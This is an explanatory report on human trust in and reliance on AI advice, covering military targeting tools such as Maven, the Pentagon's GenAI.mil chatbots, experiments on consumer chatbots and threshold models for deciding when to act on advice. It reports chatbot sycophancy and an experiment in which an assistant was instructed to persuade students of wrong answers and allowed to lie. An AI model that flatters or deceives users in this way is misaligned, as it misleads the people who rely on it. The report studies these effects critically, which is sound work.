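# Standards for human reliance on AI in high-stakes military decision support

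## Trust, reliance and AI advice in military decisions

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person information, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, summarise intelligence and compare courses of action. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also worked out how they could speed up less visible work, such as resupplying ammunition and scheduling air sorties. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. A Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, about twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official credited the platform with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that year's war with Iran.

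Each of those users must decide how far to act on what the screen shows, usually without knowing for certain whether it is correct. Most of the terms for describing that choice are older than today's AI.

### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much), its disuse (neglecting it) and its abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the performance of the people who still have to work with it. In 2004 Lee and See's *Trust in automation* explained misuse and disuse largely in terms of trust, and gave examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground.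 Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. A person relies on advice when they act on it, whether or not they check it. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of relying. Lee and See objected that merging trust with behaviour hides the other things that shape what people do, such as workload and self-confidence. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually serves the person in the task at hand.

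People do not always rely on the systems they trust, or trust the systems they rely on. In a hypothetical case, an analyst has software that counts vehicles in satellite images, and its counts have been right for months. One afternoon she needs a count for a single image with three trucks in it. She trusts the software but counts by eye because that is faster than loading the image. A month later, she has noticed the software making mistakes after an update, and she no longer trusts it. Four hundred images then arrive an hour before a briefing, and she relies on the software's counts because nobody could produce others in time. Perceived risk can also affect whether people rely on a system they trust. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile the rival definitions, proposes that people weigh their trust against the risk they see before they form an intention to act. The same analyst might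 accept a count for a weekly summary but recount by hand if a strike depended on it.

Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it is in that task. It has to be judged for the particular task because reliability changes with conditions. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how an Army corps developed Maven, Probasco (2024) recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and got the developers to improve it. If the soldiers had kept expecting the performance they saw in good weather, they would have overtrusted the algorithm without any change in their own attitude. Lee and See use "distrust" for the opposite mismatch, in which a person trusts a system less than its capabilities warrant.

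Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions in individual cases. A user who correctly believes that a system is right nine times in ten, and accepts all its advice, is perfectly calibrated but still acts on the one recommendation in ten that is wrong. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard, which requires following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and argue that trust scores do not show whether people achieve it. A user who accepts all the advice of an accurate system will perform well on most tests without exercising any judgment. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, on tasks from fields such as education, business and leisure, so the concept is better supported than any estimate of how well professionals meet the standard.

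### Errors in both directions

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (error of commission) | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It produces errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the system did not flag it. Omissions fit the table only if the lack of an alert counts as advice that nothing is there. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) illustrate errors of commission with the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system, which did not use AI. People believed its figures despite substantial contrary evidence,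 and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that is better than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of automation bias among West Point cadets, give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Parasuraman and Riley found a more ordinary cause of disuse in false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

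The table has two limits. First, the person deciding does not know which row applies, or she would not need the advice. A rule to follow right advice and reject wrong advice is therefore useless to her, and any workable rule has to refer to what she can know or check at the time. Second, the table assumes that a right answer exists. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have stretched calibration from well-defined tasks to decisions in which the goals and options are uncertain. Military advice includes both kinds. Whether a shape in an image is a missile launcher has an answer, even if nobody learns it, but whether destroying the launcher tonight serves the campaign may have no answer that anybody could score.

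### From sensor data to a commander's approval

Defense One (2026), drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes US targeting as a sequence of jobs. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units. Maven shortens several of these jobs and links them on one screen.

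The fullest public account of the software is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It relies on demonstrations and documents from Palantir and the Pentagon, which have reason to show the platform at its best. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* quotes a former senior defence official who called one such demonstration video an "extended Palantir commercial" and denied that AI was running the war. With that caution, a recommendation to strike one suspected missile launcher would proceed roughly as follows.

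1. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals onto one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. The analyst relies on the software to have combined the feeds correctly, and on the records beneath them to be current.
2. A computer-vision model finds a shape in the imagery, labels it and draws a yellow box around it. The analyst looks and confirms or rejects the label. She relies on the model for the label, which she can at least compare with the picture, and for the absence of boxes everywhere else, which she mostly cannot check. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day of the company's images.
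3. A few clicks turn the detection into an entry in the targeting workflow. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Staff rely on the ranking for what they look at first and, when time is short, for what they look at in any detail.
4. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer who picks among them relies on the figures behind each option and on the algorithm not having left out a better one.
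5. The request goes up the chain of command. The commander, with a lawyer's advice, approves or refuses it. Both rely on the label, the ranking and the options, and on any estimate of civilian harm that the software supplies.

After the strike, the same platform stores the damage assessment. According to Klare, it can use such assessments to produce a new target list, so relying on the platform in one round of targeting can affect which targets it lists in the next.

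The first step can fail even when every algorithm works. On February 28, 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that intelligence maps still did not show that the site, once part of a military base, was a school. A reviewer who checked the target against the same maps would have found nothing wrong. It remains unclear whether AI played a part, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause.

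Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The steps above are consistent with his statement, but they also show that it settles little. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software structures the decision before the human enters it. Reliance also changes form as information moves up the chain of command. If an analyst accepts a wrong label, the commander receives it as a finding that a human has confirmed, and may trust it as he trusts the analyst. He can then be relying heavily on the software while believing that he is relying on his staff.

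### Autonomous weapons and chatbots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further action by a person. A decision-support system still needs a person to act before an attack. This is one reason such systems have drawn much less debate, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, and why the main US directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover them. The difference between the two is shrinking. After conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the process can run automatically until a person's only task is to approve the target, after which the system makes the connection to the weapon. This is still formally decision support, but how much it differs in practice from an autonomous weapon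 depends on what the person does before approving the target.

The other kind of system is the general chatbot, which staff use to draft, summarise and search, for instance through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models. Testers can score a vehicle detector on its one job, using images whose contents they know, but a chatbot answers almost any question, so its score on one kind of question is weak evidence of how well it will answer another. The two kinds of system have started to merge. CSIS describes tools inside Maven that let users query their own documents and consult AI assistants, with Anthropic's Claude as the first language model behind them. An officer may therefore use the same sort of conversational software on a targeting platform as she does at home.

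### What a standard can regulate

A reliance standard is a rule on when a person may act on AI advice and what checks must come first. It can set requirements for the user's conduct, the system's tested performance, and the procedure that connects the two. This division follows Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who trace automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and treat each as a place to intervene.

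A rule on conduct might require an analyst to open the original image before confirming a label, or to qualify on the system before using it. A rule on performance might set a minimum accuracy, measured on the terrain and in the weather where the unit will operate. Rules on procedure cover who reviews what, in what order and with how much time. They might require a second analyst to work without seeing the first one's answer, or a lawyer to review the evidence as well as the summary.

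Addressing one of these can leave the others untouched. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles because the controls on its steering software might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla issued an update with more prominent alerts but no training, and the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation the following April. Procedure can matter as much as the technology. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two American air-defence systems and find that the Army operated its Patriot missiles with a bias towards the system, while the Navy operated Aegis with a bias towards the human. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, which shows that putting human judgment first is not enough by itself to prevent mistakes.

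Civilian institutions such as hospitals already regulate all three, and armed forces may not need anything different. A doctor and a targeting officer could follow the same rule, perhaps that a person must check advice in proportion to the harm a mistake would do. War would then require more checking under the same rule. But military conditions might undermine an assumption behind the civilian rule, such as that somebody has time to check the advice, or that somebody will eventually find out whether it was right. Four differences could have that effect: the stakes, the scope for verification (checking a recommendation against evidence that does not come from the system that made it), the time pressure, and how people answer for mistakes. Do these differences call for a different standard in war, or for the same standard applied to different facts?

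## How people come to trust consumer AI

Many people who use AI in the armed forces had already used a chatbot at home, where nobody gave them a rule for when to believe it, so they worked one out from experience. Users usually form a first impression, then keep using the chatbot and see few failures. They then decide whether checking its answers is worth the effort, and eventually they act out of habit. Researchers know more about the early stages than the later ones because their experiments rarely last more than one session.

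### First impressions

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that students relied heavily on an AI assistant from the start and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had expected people to rely on it only after it had been right a few times. The participants, psychology undergraduates, answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and could change their answers afterwards. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, right or wrong. When it disagreed with a student on the first question, it changed the student's mind 84% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 57% of the time if it was arguing for the wrong one.

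Part of people's trust in AI comes from conversing with it. In a later experiment with 420 students, some talked to the assistant while others saw only a one-line message stating its answer. On the last question, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer after the student had chosen the right one and felt about 95% sure of it. 42% of the students who talked to the assistant gave up the right answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the one-line message. In another experiment, students followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), though this may only mean that the AI argued better than fellow students did. All these percentages are probably close to the maximum, because the researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, which companies don't do when they set up a consumer chatbot.

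The length and tone of an AI's answers also affect how much people trust them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They overestimated less when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal measure of confidence. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. If a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything, people can't use its wording to judge which answers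 to doubt.

The evidence on brand and human-like manner is thinner. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Trust was associated with how expert the students thought ChatGPT was and how they saw its ethical risks, but neither its reputation nor its human-likeness significantly predicted trust. Brand may still have an effect that the study could not detect, since every student rated the same well-known product. A famous name could also affect whether people try a product in the first place.

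Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with winning a student over in their conversations, but this correlation does not show that flattery was the cause. Cheng and colleagues (2025) varied sycophancy directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Users therefore trust a model partly because it agrees with them, which is not evidence that it is accurate.

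### Repeated use with few visible failures

Jones and colleagues tested whether experience corrects overly favourable first impressions of an AI assistant. They fixed how often the assistant was right on the first four questions, then measured how many students it persuaded on a fifth. They gave the 123 students in one experiment the right answer after each conversation, but never gave it to the 128 students in the next.

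| The assistant's record on the first four questions | Won over on the fifth, when students learned the right answers | Won over on the fifth, when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students were not told the right answers, four straight mistakes by the assistant did not make them less likely to follow it. The rates at which students followed the assistant were high partly because they had felt unsure about the fifth question, but the pattern held in the larger experiment, where students began with a confident and correct answer. Among students in that experiment who learned the right answers, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Among those who did not learn them, the assistant with a perfect record persuaded 38% and the one that had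 always been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The students had read a warning that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, much like the disclaimers chatbot companies put under their text boxes. They were also partly aware of the problem. In the experiment without feedback, they rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they relied on both about equally. This is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between attitude and reliance.

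Outside the laboratory, chatbots are right far more often than this assistant was. But a user who notices few failures cannot tell whether the chatbot made few or she missed some. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than the others did (3.43 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Good experiences may have led them to trust it, or they may have used it more because they already trusted it. Students who believed they understood how language models work trusted it slightly less than those who did not (3.06 against 3.35).

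### The effort of checking

Users can check a chatbot's answers, but checking takes time, and people often use chatbots to save time. In three experiments with about 1,300 participants, Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, studied what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI system's answer without evaluating it. They contrast it with ordinary delegation, such as following a satnav, in which people hand over a task but keep reasoning about the result.

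The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, while 238 could consult ChatGPT on the same screen. Without telling them, the researchers had set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random.

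People with access to ChatGPT opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. They solved 71% of the puzzles when ChatGPT was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 46% for people working alone. Their confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers grew.

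Many participants probably saw no reason to check. Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because checking was easy. Adding ten cents to $1.10 is enough to show that the total is too high. Outside the laboratory, ChatGPT seldom gets half of such puzzles wrong, so some of what Shaw and Nave call surrender may have been a reasonable expectation of correct answers, which did not hold in the experiment.

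Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested 3,132 people in five experiments, using questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. The questions were about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and people could answer "I don't know". In the first experiment, people without AI gave that answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI gave it 6% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, where nothing was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

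The researchers deliberately chose a weak model, and several stronger ones got many of the same questions right, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people go wrong with current chatbots. They do show that people more readily feel they know enough to commit themselves when an answer is available. People usually check because they are unsure. Someone who would have said "I don't know" has a reason to look further, and the chatbot's answer removes that reason even when it is wrong.

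### Habit

These experiments were too short for anyone to form a habit, so the evidence about habit is indirect. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with no money at stake asked the AI about more than five of the six questions on average. In their last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do above search results. Among those with no money at stake, "I don't know" fell from 35% of responses to 1%. AI advice can therefore affect people who did not choose to consult it, and showing it by default can substitute for a habit of asking.

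In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 315 of 485 people consulted the AI chat at least twice across seven puzzles, and the other 170 consulted it once or never. The frequent users scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI but no lower on a test of reasoning ability. Equally able people can therefore differ widely in their attitudes to consulting AI, and a rule for a whole workforce has to allow for both frequent and infrequent users.

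In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) suggested that people may grow more complacent as they encounter more automation. Students at an American university averaged 51.5 on a scale, from 16 to 80, of complacency about everyday automation such as cash machines. Students at the same university had averaged 43.4 about three years earlier, though two samples are not much evidence of a trend.

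### Why use can grow while stated trust stays low

In surveys, people express less trust in AI than the experiments would suggest, but many also report relying on its output without checking it. The largest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie and colleagues (2025), of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and early 2025. Two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In countries that the researchers had also surveyed before the release of ChatGPT, trust had fallen while use had risen. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it.

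This is partly because the survey question and the daily decision concern different things. A person who is asked whether she trusts AI may think of lost jobs, surveillance or faked videos. When she asks a chatbot to shorten an email, she only has to decide whether the result will be good enough. People in the survey had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effects on society, which is consistent with this explanation. Trust also varies by task. The students in Bouyzourn and Birch's study trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and were much more doubtful about its citations. Someone who mostly uses it for tasks she trusts it with can use it every day and still give it a middling score overall.

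Trying a chatbot takes seconds, so a person who expects it to fail one time in three may still find it worth asking. At work, people may use one because their employer expects them to. Growing use is therefore poor evidence that people have come to believe what they read, and people who say they have little trust in chatbots may still use them carelessly.

### What corrects misplaced trust, and where correction fails

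Everyday use of consumer AI supplies some of the feedback that Jones and colleagues withheld from half their students. If a chatbot invents a step in a recipe, the cook finds out at dinner, and code with a mistake in it often fails to run. Such errors show up within hours, do little harm and are easy to undo, and a user who has had enough of them can switch to another product. One postgraduate whom Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist, though he kept using it for grammar.

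In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the AI chat, compared with 20% in the other half. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Even with both, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers, on puzzles they could have checked with simple arithmetic.

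Switching products is a limited safeguard because users can respond only to errors they notice. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it may also favor chatbots that flatter users. If people prefer to return to a model that agrees with them, competition for customers could make chatbots more pleasant without making them more accurate.

People fail to correct misplaced trust in an AI when evidence of its mistakes is late, confusing or absent. Jones and colleagues point out that it may take years to see whether advice on money, diet or careers was good, and that other causes will have affected the outcome by then. Similarly, someone who gets false reassurance about a mole from an app may find out months later, when treatment is harder. Errors in legal advice can be even harder to notice. Suppose a tenant moves out because a chatbot tells her she has missed the deadline to contest an eviction.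 If she actually had another week, nothing that happens after she leaves will reveal the mistake.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 UK adults 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI system's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated how far they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy, without learning which predictions were right. Their ratings came no closer to the system's real performance as they worked through the cases. Some participants had seen beforehand that slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could change the result. This affected the calibration of their ratings of individual predictions, but not of their trust in the system as a whole. All participants were judging strangers' photographs,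 so worry about their own health played no part, yet the reliability scores and maps still did not make up for not knowing which predictions were right.

### The Pentagon's own chatbots

Since December 2025 the US Department of Defense has offered its staff commercial chatbots through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened with a government version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026 the department announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok, and said that 1.7 million people in its workforce of about 3 million had used the portal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Officials have given other figures that are hard to reconcile with this one. In late September, one reported figure was more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That same week another official said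 that 1.7 million people had ever used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The half-million figure is the most useful for judging reliance, because someone who logged in only once may not have relied on the chatbots for anything.

The growth in use is weak evidence of trust, since staff were under orders to use AI. When the portal opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to them that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day". The launch was so abrupt that some Army staff mistook the pop-up on their screens for a cyberattack.

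Most of the known uses of the Pentagon's AI platform are office work. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* lists job descriptions, meeting notes and budgets. It also cites a claim by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that reports to Congress now take five hours of staff time instead of 200. Staff who spend five hours on such a report can hardly be repeating the research behind it, so they must be relying on the software for much of the content. The platform is also moving closer to operations. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a GenAI.mil task force has been streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Harper reports plans to put commercial models on secret and top-secret networks.

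The Pentagon's launch announcement promised free training for all staff and said its purpose was to build their confidence in using AI. That aim makes sense for staff who might otherwise ignore a useful tool, but it is wrong for those who already believe too much of what a chatbot writes. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, access to AI raised people's confidence without any training. The announcement also told staff that connecting Gemini to Google Search made its output reliable. The Next Web noted in June 2026 that the department had published no error rates or other assessment of the portal's output, so users had no official figure for judging how far to trust it.

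### Does consumer trust carry over into the armed forces?

Familiarity with consumer AI does seem to carry over to work. Michael said that exposure to it outside work had helped adoption because staff already knew how chatbots work. The Pentagon has also promoted its version of ChatGPT by promising "a familiar commercial experience" in a secure environment. But a person can know how to use a chatbot without believing its answers. Michael was also explaining his own department's success, and he cited no measurement.

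The most quoted example of a senior officer's attitude to chatbots predates the portal. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". Business Insider reported that he was exploring how a chatbot could help with decisions that affected his soldiers and their readiness, in the daily work of command, not in combat. He spoke about the chatbot as warmly as any consumer might, but his remarks don't establish whether he checked its answers or what he would have done with a bad one.

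Pak and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, though it predates today's chatbots. They surveyed 53 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, 59 civilian students and 36 older adults. Each person read 16 short stories about someone using everyday automation, from spell-checkers and cash machines to insulin pumps, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should trust it. The device worked well in half of the stories and poorly in the rest.

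The cadets and the students gave similar ratings overall, but only the students rated reliable devices significantly higher than unreliable ones. Students gave reliable devices 5.6 and unreliable ones 3.5, while cadets gave them 4.5 and 4.8. The researchers suggest that military culture teaches people to trust teammates and authority, and that cadets may treat a machine as a teammate. They did not measure this, so they had no direct evidence that cadets saw a cash machine that way. Each combination of field, reliability and type of automation also appeared in only one story, so some of the differences may reflect opinions about a particular device, although the students read the same stories and did distinguish reliable devices from unreliable ones.

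The cadets gave devices that supplied information 5.8 and those that made or carried out a decision 3.5, while the students rated the two kinds about equally. If this pattern extends to military AI, officers may be least guarded with software that only informs them, such as a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports. The implications for software that recommends a target are less clear. Human-factors researchers usually count recommending an option as a form of decision automation, but most of the devices in the decision stories acted on their own.

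The survey did not test whether trust in consumer products carries over to military ones, since no participant moved from one to the other. It does show that researchers cannot assume soldiers will respond to automation as civilian students do. The experiments of Jones and colleagues, whose participants were all psychology undergraduates, may therefore not apply to a military headquarters. Kahn and colleagues' comparison of cadets with the public is more directly relevant because it concerns AI.

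Private use of chatbots could make service members trust a military system more or less, but either effect is conjecture. An officer who sees the same text box at work as at home may expect it to perform as well, even though the questions are different. He may also assume that somebody has vetted a tool his department tells him to use, and so trust it more than the one on his phone. But military staff work under procedures that require a second opinion, and people who think of a chatbot as something for emails may be wary of it when lives are at stake. To find out, researchers would have to record how service members use chatbots in private, give them a military system with a known error rate, and see whether the heaviest private users accept more of its mistakes.

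## When it is rational to act on AI advice

Accepting a chatbot's recipe without checking it is usually sensible, because a mistake does little harm and checking takes time. Whether it is also sensible to accept a recommended air strike unchecked depends on how often the advice is right, how much harm each kind of mistake does and how good the available check is. A simple model combines these quantities into a standard for judging people's decisions, though it does not describe how people make them.

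### Acting or declining

Suppose software recommends a strike on a suspected missile launcher. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is right. Let L be the loss from acting on it when it is wrong, for instance by destroying a bus, and let B be the loss from not acting on it when it is right, in which case the launcher survives and fires. Acting on right advice and declining wrong advice count as no loss.

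If the officer acts without checking, her expected loss is (1 − p)L. If she declines, it is pB. Acting is therefore better when (1 − p)L is smaller than pB, which rearranges to:

p > L/(L + B)

If a wrong strike and a missed launcher are equally bad, the threshold for acting on advice to strike is a 50% chance that the advice is right. If a wrong strike is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 98%, and if a missed launcher is 50 times as bad, it is 2%. Advice that is right 95% of the time can therefore be too unreliable to act on or far more reliable than necessary, depending on the losses. Only the ratio of the losses matters here, so doubling both does not change the threshold.

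The formula comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer proposed it in 1975 for deciding whether to treat patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states that a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. Replacing H with L gives the formula above.

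Doctors do not seem to follow calculated treatment thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023), a review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, found calculated thresholds of around 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20–50%. One explanation the researchers offer is that doctors count a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. The doctors' reasoning may be sound, since the calculation may have used the wrong losses. An officer who thinks it worse to kill a civilian by mistake than to fail to prevent a death would likewise set L higher than a count of deaths would suggest.

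### Adding a check

The officer may also be able to check the recommendation first. Suppose the check catches a share d of wrong recommendations, wrongly rejects a share f of right ones, and costs c, including any harm from the delay. If she follows its result, her expected loss is:

(1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfB + c

The first term covers mistakes that the check misses, and the second covers good advice that it rejects. The table gives the expected losses when p is 0.95, d is 0.8 and f is 0.05.

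| Losses | Act unchecked | Decline | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, B = 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0575 + c |
| L = 50, B = 1 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5475 + c |
| L = 50, B = 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 2.875 + c |

When a wrong strike and a missed target each count as a loss of 1, checking is not worthwhile even if it adds no loss from delay. Out of 100 recommendations, a check would on average catch four wrong ones but reject nearly five right ones, because right ones are much more common. When a wrong strike is 50 times as bad as a missed target, acting without a check is the worst choice. Checking is then best if the loss from delay is less than about 0.40. If the loss is greater, the officer should decline the recommendation.

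When both losses are 50, acting without checking is best. A ship's crew facing an apparent missile is in roughly this position, since they may shoot down an airliner if they fire and lose the ship if they don't. Acting unchecked is best here as much because the check is poor as because the decision is urgent. If the check wrongly rejected only 1% of good advice, its expected loss would fall to 0.975 plus c, and a crew with a few seconds to spare should use them to check.

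A check is worth making only when the answer is uncertain enough. De Rooij and colleagues describe two thresholds for a medical test. A doctor should not treat below the lower threshold and should treat above the upper one, so the test is useful only between them. With L at 50 and B at 1, a check that causes no loss itself is worthwhile when p is between 91.3% and 99.9%. If checking causes a loss of 0.2, the range narrows to between 93.2% and 99.4%. If the loss is more than about 0.74, the check is never worthwhile, and the officer can only decline or act without it.

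More recommendations can have the same effect. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore, check or trust a scientific paper. As AI makes papers easier to write while readers' attention stays fixed, each check takes attention away from more papers, and readers check only a shrinking group of authors with middling reputations. In the limit, they use the author's reputation to decide whether to ignore or trust almost every paper. Something similar could happen to analysts if software multiplied targets faster than commanders added staff, because analysts would have less time to check each target.

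A person can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which a worker is more likely to find a mistake the longer he looks. In one example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, and a worker underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold. He appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 once the mistakes he missed are counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. This favours caution, but the model assumes that checking never rejects good work. In missile defence, where a false rejection could sink the ship, excessive suspicion might do just as much harm.

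In Lijo's model, a worker who knows an AI's error rate checks its output less as it improves. Until the AI is accurate enough to use unchecked, improving it therefore does not reduce the share of finished work that contains a mistake. If targeting followed this pattern, a more accurate system would make strikes faster but no less prone to error.

### When targets are rare

The probability p that something a classifier has flagged really is a target can be far lower than the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of combatants and 90% of civilians, and an army applies it to 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants. It flags 90 of the combatants and 990 of the 9,900 civilians. Of the 1,080 people flagged, only 8.3% are combatants.

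*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap and gives the general formula, which is Bayes' rule. If π is the share of targets in the population, s the share of targets that the system flags and q the share of innocent people that it flags, then:

p = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

When a flag has an 8.3% chance of being correct, acting on it is better than declining only if missing a combatant is more than 11 times as bad as attacking a civilian. Adding the check from the previous example would not make the system reliable enough. It would pass 198 civilians and about 86 combatants, so roughly 70% of the people it passed would still be civilians.

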